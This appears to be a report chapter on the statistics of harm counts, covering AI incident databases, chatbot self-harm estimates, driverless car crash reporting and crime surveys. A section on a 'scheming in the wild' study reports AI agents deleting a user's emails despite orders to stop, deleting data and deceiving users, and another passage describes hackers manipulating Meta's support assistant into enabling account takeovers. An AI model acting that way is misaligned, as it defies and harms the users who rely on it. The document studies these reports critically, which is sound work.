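A count can also become exaggerated when people attach it to a broader definition. In March 1997, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity set up by the American motoring association, published *Aggressive Driving: Three Studies*. For one of the studies, the security consultant Louis Mizell collected 10,037 incidents between January 1990 and September 1996 from 30 newspapers, insurance claims and reports from 16 police departments. The incidents killed 218 people and injured 12,610. The yearly number rose 51 percent, from 1,129 in 1990 to 1,708 in 1995.

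Mizell's definition was fairly narrow by later standards. He counted cases in which an angry or impatient driver or passenger deliberately injured or killed someone, or tried to, after a traffic dispute. But he also included drivers who deliberately rammed buildings and people who used cars as weapons in domestic violence, which are different problems from traffic disputes.

At a House subcommittee hearing on road rage in July 1997, Ricardo Martinez, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, testified that behavior associated with aggressive driving contributed to about a third of crashes and two-thirds of the resulting deaths. That came to roughly 28,000 deaths a year. Mizell had found about 33 a year, more than 800 times fewer, because he counted deliberate violence, while Martinez's figure covered common offenses such as speeding, tailgating and running red lights.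 Someone who heard both figures could easily think enraged drivers killed 28,000 people a year.

The journalist Michael Fumento argued in *The Atlantic* in August 1998 that the press had invented the road rage epidemic. He pointed out that the phrase "road rage" had hardly appeared in the press before 1994 but appeared in thousands of stories in 1997. The 218 deaths in Mizell's count were fewer than one in 1,000 road deaths in the period, and total road deaths had fallen by about 6 percent between 1990 and 1995.

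That conclusion went further than his evidence. A category this small could have doubled without any visible effect on total road deaths. The new phrase also can't explain increases that came before journalists began to use it. Mizell warned that most incidents never reached a newspaper or a police report. Neither Mizell's data nor Fumento's could show whether drivers had become more violent or whether reporters and police had recorded more of the violence.

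In 1998 Arizona created a separate offense of aggressive driving, which applies to drivers who speed and commit at least two other listed violations while creating an immediate danger. To judge that law, legislators needed to know how often such combinations cause crashes. They could not learn this from the shootings and deliberate rammings that Mizell counted, because those were already crimes.

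### What the entries can show

One well-documented entry is enough to prove that a harm can happen. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant on Instagram to link other people's accounts to new email addresses, then took over accounts, including that of the former Obama White House. Allmendinger and colleagues include this case among their examples, and the record includes the weakness, the company responsible and the people harmed. A legislator considering stricter identity checks for automated account recovery could learn a good deal from it, but would need Meta's logs to find out how many accounts were at risk.

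Similar entries can also help explain what happens after a harm. Richards and colleagues compared incidents that companies had responded to publicly with those they had not. Only 5.8 percent of new incidents had a response on record. They also found that cases with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to produce the strongest demands for new laws. They warn that these patterns may not hold for incidents outside the database.

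The databases are less helpful for identifying the organizations involved. In the combined dataset, 3,828 incidents involved people misusing AI, and 1,706 of those records did not name the organization that provided or deployed the system. A ranking of companies by number of incidents would therefore leave out much of this misuse.

The OECD makes this clear in the title of its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. When a theme's share declines, other AI harms are getting more of the coverage, but the harms in that theme may be just as common as before. A bill's sponsor could be equally precise about the AIID by saying, "In early 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents for 2025, most of them drawn from news reports."

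## Deciding whether a rise is real

The AIID's 55 percent rise, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, will probably make a legislator wonder whether AI became more dangerous. Rearranging the identity for recorded counts shows that the answer also depends on how exposure and the reporting rate changed:

**change in harm rate = change in count ÷ (change in exposure × change in reporting rate)**

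Suppose the incident count tripled while use doubled and the share of harms that get recorded grew by half. The harm rate per use then changed by a factor of 3 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 1, which means it stayed the same.

This gives a procedure for any trend:

1. Fix the question before looking at the counts: who could suffer the harm, which events qualify, and which two periods to compare.
2. Estimate exposure in both periods, preferably from the same source.
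3. Look for anything that changed how harms reach the record, such as a new law, a new form, a burst of publicity or an extra editor.
4. Work out whether harm per use rose or fell under each plausible combination of estimates. If the direction depends on the combination, the answer is that nobody can tell.

The third step is the hardest because few people measure reporting rates. An analyst can still calculate how much the reporting rate would have to change to explain the whole rise, and judge whether a change that large is believable.

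### Questions, tiers and trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues turned much of this into a formal framework in 2026. An analyst starts by asking how many harmful events happened in a given period among specific people or systems with a specific exposure. "How many AI incidents were there last year?" is inadequate because it leaves out the population and the exposure. A question that includes both is "Among US adults who got a call from a cloned voice, how many lost money in 2025?", although it may be impossible to answer.

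The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period and grades the evidence in four tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | A company's user figures multiplied by a survey percentage |
| 3 | Experts' judgment of a plausible range | A panel's lowest and highest estimates |
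| 4 | Nothing adequate, so the analyst abstains | A range whose top is more than 100 times its bottom |

A result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate used to calculate it. Even an accurate count of crashes gives only a rough crash rate when divided by a rough guess at mileage.

Finally, the analyst puts the trend into one of four categories, which the framework calls trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
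|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish either direction, the trend is "unclassifiable".

The label "mitigating" is easy to misread because total harm can still grow when it applies, if use rises faster than the risk per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading the label alongside the estimates it is based on.

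The framework has no separate step for changes in reporting. Its creators argue that biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, which is true of a bias that stays the same. A database that always misses nine harms in ten can still show a trend correctly. But if it misses nine in ten one year and eight in ten the next, its count will double even if the actual number of harms hasn't changed.

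### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns how many conversations there were, in 2024 and in 2025, in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

News-based counts were little help in deciding whether the rise was real. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 to 12, but nearly all the conversations those entries represented came from two broad accounts, so Mengesha and colleagues used the figures only as minimums. Under their rules, analysts should not draw a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period, which excludes the AIID here.

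For the main estimate, the researchers used OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to the estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had also published results on how often its models gave undesirable answers in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, the researchers put the share of undesirable answers at 60 percent through July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

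| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

They classified the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. Harm grew in total, but each conversation became safer. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but the result is about right.)

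The growth in users contributes almost nothing to the finding that chatbots became safer. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying conversations by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by conversations returns that share. The finding therefore depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models. If the test conversations were harder than ordinary ones, the 60 percent figure is too high for ordinary use. The estimate also assumes that every other company's chatbot improved on the same schedule as ChatGPT. Most of the publicized deaths involved teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots designed to agree with them. An average across all users could hide a worsening trend in that group.

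Whether harm appears to rise also depends on the periods compared. Repeating the calculation month by month, assuming steady growth in users, gives about 270,000 harmful conversations in December 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 in December 2025. On the same assumptions, harm rose by two-thirds from one year to the next but fell by half from one December to the next. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single period. A legislator drafting a bill in January 2026 would need the December comparison more, since it reflects the chatbots then in use.

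The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each result. The published weights are 58.6 percent for Mitigating, 31.6 percent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for Escalating.

The ranges imply a probability of about 82 percent that chatbots became safer, because harm per conversation fell in that share of draws. It rose in about 14 percent. The 58.6 percent figure is lower because the method is deliberately cautious. It subtracts the 14 percent from the 82 percent, divides the remaining 68 percent between Mitigating and Escalating, and counts everything else as Unclassifiable. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses, so neither 58.6 nor 82 percent is as precise as it looks.

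### Driverless cars, and three questions without an answer

The data on driverless cars are better. US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

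The 2025 rate depends on an uncertain mileage estimate. The industry's published total stopped in May, so the researchers extrapolated from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. They assumed that Waymo drove about 59 percent of all miles, the average of its 49 percent share of mileage in May and its 68 percent share of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with a 49 percent share and about 7.5 with a 68 percent share. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell under either assumption, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

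The agency also relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025, so companies no longer had to report some crashes with only minor property damage. That would lower the count without making any car safer. But based on the researchers' mileage figures, the rule change would explain the whole improvement only if companies had left out about 740 crashes, which is unlikely for a change that covered only minor damage and came halfway through the year. None of this shows whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, which would require a comparison with crashes in ordinary cars.

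The other three worked examples were all unclassifiable. For wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, the AIID had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the six for 2024 represented between 15 and 71 people. An American Civil Liberties Union list had two documented cases in each of those years. State and local police do not publish how often they run facial recognition searches, so there was no usable exposure figure to compare with either count.

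For scams that use deepfakes to sell fake investments, the researchers found that total investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but they could not find out how many people scammers had approached. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, one company's data showed that breaches at those firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The sample of large firms was too small and unstable to trust.

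A rise in crimes is harder to classify than a rise in accidents because scammers don't report their failed attempts the way a car company records its mileage. A verdict of "unclassifiable" can still help a legislature, because a law could often require the missing figure. For example, a bill could require police departments to publish how many facial recognition searches they run.

### Incidents per user

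The same procedure can be applied to the AIID's 55 percent rise, with ChatGPT's weekly users as the measure of AI use. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average was 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, or 2.6 times as many. That works out to 1.06 AIID incidents per million weekly users in 2024 and 0.63 in 2025, a fall of about 40 percent.

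This assumes that the AIID caught the same share of incidents in both years. Other assumptions give other results:

| If the AIID's reporting rate | Harm per user |
|---|---|
| Rose by half | Fell by 60% |
| Stayed the same | Fell by 41% |
| Fell by 40% | Stayed about the same |
| Fell by half | Rose by 19% |

A 40 percent drop in the reporting rate is quite possible. Contributors will record a smaller share of incidents if AI use and harm grow 2.6-fold but their working hours do not. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026, or about 50 a month. That pace depends on how fast people submit and edit entries as well as how much harm occurs. But the reporting rate may instead have risen, because journalists were paying closer attention to AI.

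The number of ChatGPT users is a poor measure of exposure. Someone can lose money to a cloned voice, or go to jail because of a faulty face match, without using a chatbot. One user may ask a single question a week while another leaves an AI agent running all day, yet both count as one user. No other single denominator would suit the AIID's mix of harms either.

The OECD also notes on AIM's website that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This comparison helps correct for the growing volume of coverage. But AI news includes product launches and stock prices, so the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about business while harm stayed the same.

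The rise is therefore unclassifiable. A legislator could accurately say that recorded incidents rose 55 percent in a year when the number of ChatGPT users more than doubled, and that the data do not show whether AI became safer or more dangerous to use.

### A fivefold rise in AI "scheming"

AI agents that disobey their users rarely make the news, so Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched social media instead. *Scheming in the wild* defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers did not intend. The researchers also counted "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They collected posts from X between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, and used language models to filter them.

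| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term, a word for misbehavior or alarm, and an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model kept after instructions to include borderline cases | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The 183,420 posts were only candidate incidents, though the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts", which makes them sound like records of misbehavior. Fewer than one in 200 scored high enough to count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5. In one typical case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. The researchers accept that many such cases are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions.

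Recorded incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, candidate posts about scheming rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had simply been complaining more about AI, all three numbers should have risen by similar proportions, so the difference is good evidence against that explanation. The statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they cannot identify the cause.

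The comparison is less useful for ruling out a change in what people post. In February 2026 the story of the deleted emails went viral, and the researchers correctly counted the 112 posts they found about it as one incident. But readers of the story may have started to post screenshots of their own agents misbehaving, and each of those would count as a new incident. News stories in New York about attacks on older people had a similar effect in 1976. Such a change would barely affect the 1.7-fold figure, because more than 99 percent of the posts behind it contain no credible incident.

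New products are an even more likely cause. The agent in the email story ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts and files. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, after the count began, and several companies released more capable coding agents over the following months. A chatbot that only answers questions cannot delete a user's emails, so the opportunities for such incidents must have grown, but nobody has measured by how much. If the use of agents tripled and their users became 1.6 times as likely to post evidence, that would explain the whole 4.9-fold rise even if no agent became more prone to scheme.

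The search terms may have added to the rise. They include "openclaw" and the related names "clawdbot" and "moltbot", so the researchers must have completed the list after collection was due to start. The list could therefore catch March posts that named only OpenClaw but miss October posts that named only a product since forgotten. The effect is probably modest, because the list also includes general words such as "AI" and "agentic", and the researchers used the same terms to collect the posts used for comparison.

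The method for removing duplicates could have made the rise look too small. Software merged posts that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and more unrelated incidents will fit that description in a busy month. The software merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data. A later review separated them, but it covered only groups of three or more posts, so some real incidents from the final month may be missing from the 319.

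Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the increase, and that their method cannot reliably track how prone models are to scheme. Their data support the narrower claim that credible public reports of agents defying or deceiving their users rose about fivefold in five months. That rise could justify requiring developers to disclose such incidents, since only developers know how many tasks their agents perform.

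Critics have concentrated on the word "scheming". In June 2026 Satyen K. Bordoloi argued on the technology site Sify that the report relied more on its language than on its data to make its case, though he accepted that the findings held some truth. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, had given a related warning before the count existed. It compared research on scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into animals. A count of 698 cases is more than an anecdote, but each case still depends on someone's interpretation of a screenshot. A stricter test gives a much smaller number. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention.

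The think tank has continued counting through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, but the original paper counted 319 in the 32 days to March 12. The discrepancy may arise because the observatory is comparing calendar months or has changed its method. If the figures are comparable, the count halved between March and June and then doubled again. Comparing October with June would then give a 2.4-fold rise, while comparing October with March gives a 4.9-fold one.

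AIM then added the news about July to its own database. The entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is based on coverage of the observatory's statistics. AIM's software labeled it an incident, so a report about a rise in the observatory's count increased AIM's count by one.

### When a law changes the count

In May 2024 the REPORT Act required online platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (an adult persuading a child into sexual activity or into sending images). They already had to report child sexual abuse material. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023. In 2025, the first full year under the law, they filed 105,877, more than 12 times as many.

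NCMEC describes the rise as "a direct result" of the Act and the new total as "a more realistic reflection" of how many children traffickers exploit online. The first claim is very plausible, because no known change in trafficking would produce a twelvefold increase in two years. The second needs some care, since several reports can concern one child and some may concern none. Trafficking may have increased as well, but a jump this large would hide a real rise of 20 or even 50 percent. The old total was too low to show the scale of the problem, and the new one cannot usefully be compared with 2023. A trend can start only from 2025, and even then companies may take another year or two to adjust to the new rules.

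In the same announcement, NCMEC reports 1.4 million cases of suspected online enticement in 2025, up 156 percent from 2024, and says that such reports "continue to rise". This figure needs the same warning, but NCMEC does not mention there that the Act made these reports mandatory too, or that the duty covered only part of 2024. Some of the increase may well be real, because criminals have increasingly blackmailed teenagers with sexual images. An analyst could learn more by comparing platforms that reported enticement voluntarily before the Act with those that began only afterward.

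Police in England and Wales went through a similar change in April 2002, when they adopted the National Crime Recording Standard. Until then, some forces had recorded an alleged crime only if officers found evidence to support it. The new standard required police to record a victim's account if it probably amounted to a crime and no credible evidence contradicted it. Police therefore began counting many minor assaults that they would previously have left out of the statistics.

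England and Wales also had a second measure, the British Crime Survey. Its interviewers asked a large sample of people about crimes they had suffered, whether or not they had told the police, so the new standard could not affect the answers.

| | Year to March 2002 | Year to March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against the person recorded by police | About 650,000 | About 845,000 |
| Violent incidents estimated from the survey | About 2.7 million | About 2.7 million |

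Recorded violence rose 30 percent while the survey estimate hardly moved. The Home Office calculated that the standard had added about 23 percent to recorded violence that year, which leaves a rise of about 6 percent. The survey rules out a rise close to 30 percent, but it could have missed one of about 6 percent because its estimates have a margin of error and it did not interview children or ask about murder.

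Eight years later, politicians were still comparing figures from before and after the change. In February 2010 Chris Grayling, the Conservative opposition's home affairs spokesman, used police figures to argue that violent crime had soared under the Labour government. Michael Scholar, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to him that the comparison was likely to mislead the public.

In 2014, inspectors found that even under the new standard, the police were failing to record about a third of the violent offenses that victims reported to them. Forces tightened their procedures again, and recorded violence again rose steeply over the next few years, with no matching rise in the survey.

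## Estimating what the record misses

The number of AI harms missing from incident records has to be estimated, because there is no separate set of reports to check the records against. Inspectors in England and Wales could compare crime records with what victims had told the police, and they found that the police had left out a third of violent offenses.

For most AI harms, missing cases are probably a larger source of error than false ones. The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, so false entries could inflate its count by at most 362, but the number of incidents it missed has no upper limit. False cases can be the larger error when a machine or a survey generates the cases. Amazon's scanner produced about 250 false reports for every true one, and in a survey about something rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases.

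### How harms drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, make a record of it and get that record to someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70 percent of cases survived each step, about 12 percent would reach the database, and if half survived each step, fewer than 2 percent would. These rates are invented, but they show how moderate losses at each step can compound into a very incomplete record.

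Many victims cannot tell that AI was involved. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may receive the same email as one rejected by a person. Companies also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents. The study could include only incidents that somebody eventually caught.

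Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. McGregor described the fear of lawsuits, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to the fear of exposing trade secrets. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that AIM cannot capture telecom companies' commercially sensitive internal failures because it draws only on public news. When a company pays a customer in return for silence, the two parties most likely to tell a reporter have both agreed not to. Such settlements plausibly hide many AI harms, but there is little direct evidence of this because outsiders cannot count them.

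Other harms build up too slowly to become news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository. It warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event to report. Every account in the data came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none came from a child.

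Even when an incident is recorded, most of the harm can go uncounted. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users make sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, the number of images made in one hour would be more than 18 times the AIID's incident total for 2025, although many images may have shown the same person.

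The gap is widest in Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, with one AIID entry for every 330,000 harmful conversations they estimated for 2025. That ratio is not the reporting rate for injuries, because the estimate includes bad answers that users ignored, while most individual cases reach the news only after somebody has been hurt.

### What companies told investors

Researchers can also use the risk disclosures that US securities law requires. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with the incident databases.

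The researchers merged entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents, then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks named in the filings into 24 types, such as privacy, discrimination and security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, a company had made suitable filings both before and after the event, so they could check whether it had ever named that type of risk.

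| Did the company's filings name this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed. One of these was the accident at an Amazon warehouse in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no AI harms.

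The 50 percent figure covers only the 1,901 incidents that were already public, so it does not mean that companies hid half of their AI incidents, and it cannot be used to estimate how many never reached a database. Nor does it show that anyone broke the law, because an accident that hospitalized 24 workers may still matter little to Amazon's investors. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share falls to 42 percent, and if a mention of any AI harm counts, to 26 percent.

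A less prominent result is more informative about undercounting. Companies disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent, in their investor filings. If journalists had not covered these incidents, the filings would have revealed almost none of them. Companies may have reported some privately to other regulators, but the study had no access to such reports.

Disclosure has improved on paper, with the undisclosed share of incidents falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies mostly added AI risks to their filings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6 percent of the additions came within a year after the company had a similar incident itself. Many of the new passages are general warnings that would fit almost any company. Harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, remained almost entirely absent from the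 filings. Allmendinger and colleagues, who observed the disclosures but not the costs, suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it.

### Asking the victims

Criminologists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when the main national crime figures in the United States came from police departments. A presidential commission had interviewers ask 10,000 households about crimes they had suffered. The commission's 1967 report, *The Challenge of Crime in a Free Society*, said the survey had found about three times as many burglaries as the police figures showed and more than three and a half times as many rapes. The police figures had been too low for decades, and police records alone could not have shown by how much.

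The government's permanent version is the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask people aged 12 and over in a random sample of households what crimes they experienced in the past six months and whether the police found out. The table gives 2024 results from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

| Crime | Estimated number | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime except homicide | 6.7 million | 48% |
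| Rape or sexual assault | 561,000 | 24% |
| Simple assault | 4.1 million | 40% |
| All property crime | 13.1 million | 30% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,000 | 75% |

About 3.5 million violent crimes went unreported to the police. Some victims feared reprisals, and others thought the police would do nothing or considered the matter too trivial to report. Car theft is probably an exception because insurers usually want a police report, which suggests that people report more when they benefit from doing so.

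The figures for individual types of crime are less steady than the totals. The share of rapes and sexual assaults reported to police fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2024, while the share of robberies reported rose from 42 to 73 percent. The differences were statistically significant in the survey's tests, but they rest on few cases, and in 2024 only half of the sample answered the questionnaire used for these results. An analyst would do better to average several years than to conclude that victims suddenly changed how often they report crimes.

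The other half of the sample answered a redesigned questionnaire. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the resulting estimate for the same year as 8.2 million violent crimes, 23 percent higher than the old questionnaire's. For rape and sexual assault, the new estimate was 62 percent higher. Some of the difference may be chance, but the wording of the questions evidently matters a lot. If none of the extra violent crimes were reported to police, the share reported would be 39 percent instead of 48. The new questionnaire's preliminary estimate for 2025 is 7.5 million, a drop that chance could explain. Compared with the old questionnaire's 6.7 million, it would look like a rise. The full report for 2025 is due in 2027.

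Fewer people now agree to take part in the victimization survey. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) puts the response rate at about 49 percent in 2024, down from nearly 90 percent in 1993. In 2025, 53 percent of households took part and 78 percent of eligible people in those households answered, for an overall response rate of about 41 percent. If victims are more or less willing to answer than other people, the estimates will be wrong, and the published margins of error do not account for this.

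An AI version would have to start with experiences people can recognize. Interviewers could ask whether, in the past six months, someone had called pretending to be a relative in trouble or shared a fake sexual image of the respondent, or whether a chatbot had encouraged the respondent to do something dangerous. They would ask about AI only after a yes, and would then ask how the person knew it was involved. They should record "the police found the software" and "the voice sounded strange" as separate answers. They would also ask about the date, any money lost or injury suffered, and whether the respondent had told the police, the company or nobody. The answers to that last question would give an estimate of the reporting rate, which most AI counts lack.

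No country appears to run a survey like this regularly. The deepfake polls by Ofcom and Crest Advisory each covered part of it once, with different questions. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has added special questionnaires on identity theft and fraud to the victimization survey in some years, so it could probably add one on AI without building a new sample. Such a survey would still miss applicants who never learned that software had rejected them. Investigators would need to test the software or examine employers' records to find those cases.

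### Two overlapping lists

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If two-thirds of the tagged fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about two-thirds of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. Let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the number of incidents on each list, and m the number on both. The second list contains a share n₂/N of all incidents. If it caught incidents on the first list at the same rate as any others, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, which rearranges to:

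**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 200 are in both. The estimated total is 300 × 400 ÷ 200 = 600. Together the databases contain 500 different incidents (300 + 400 − 200), so about 100 are in neither.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. That fails when both lists depend on the same newspapers. In this example there are really 1,000 incidents, and journalists cover 600 of them:

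| | Real incidents | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by a newspaper | 600 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Not covered | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **400** | **200** |

The formula gives 600 again, which is the correct number of incidents the newspapers covered. It misses the other 400 because they had no chance of appearing on either list and so don't affect the overlap. If editors of both lists also prefer the same sensational stories, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. With 250 incidents in common, the estimate would be 480, fewer than the newspapers covered.

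Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources, so an estimate from those two would very likely be too low. It could still serve as a minimum if the entries are genuine and the analyst has matched them correctly. Missed matches would raise the estimate, for example from 600 to 800 if the analyst recognized only 150 of the 200 shared incidents. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they told their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. That makes sense for a catalog, since a wrong merger erases an incident, but a two-list estimate based on their matches would tend to be too high.

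A better second list would come from a source independent of the press, such as insurance claims, hospital records or court files. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes a similar approach to migrant deaths. It records which of several reporting systems caught each fatal incident and how many people died in it, then estimates how many incidents all the systems missed and how many people died in those. Estimating the number of victims would matter for AI as well, because one missed entry could represent a single victim or thousands.

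### Crash reports for automated cars

A government can also order companies to report. The main nationwide US example is the Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It also covers the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

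At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, and only if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed away. A total that spans June 2025 therefore mixes two definitions of a reportable crash.

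NHTSA publishes the reports, though companies can ask it to withhold some details, including the description of what happened. The agency warns against using the reports to compare manufacturers because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, and because some manufacturers learn of crashes automatically from the car while others have to wait for a customer or the police to tell them.

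Journalists compared manufacturers as soon as the first data came out in June 2022. Much of the coverage led with Tesla, which accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with the technology on American roads, and those cars sent crash data to the company. A manufacturer whose cars didn't send this data could have had just as many crashes and reported far fewer. Autopilot may still have been more dangerous than its rivals, but the crash counts are not enough to establish that.

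People also compare driverless cars' crash reports with police data on human drivers. NHTSA researchers have estimated that drivers don't tell the police about roughly 60 percent of crashes that damage only property. If a driverless car and a human driver had the same number of these crashes, and the company reported all of them while the human reported 40 percent, the driverless car would appear to crash two and a half times as often. Counting each report as a separate crash can also inflate the total, because two companies may report the same crash and later send updates.

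A legal duty does not guarantee full reports either. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting crash reports months late.

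Despite these faults, the order let researchers classify a trend with some confidence, which is rare in this field. Few other AI harms are as easy to report as a crash, because a crash is sudden and visible, and the company usually knows that its own car was involved.

### What the AI reporting laws cover

The newer laws apply to AI more broadly, but they require reports from few companies and about few events. Under the European Union's AI Act, Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", and Article 73 applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Both articles require reports of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues summarize as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm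 to property or the environment.

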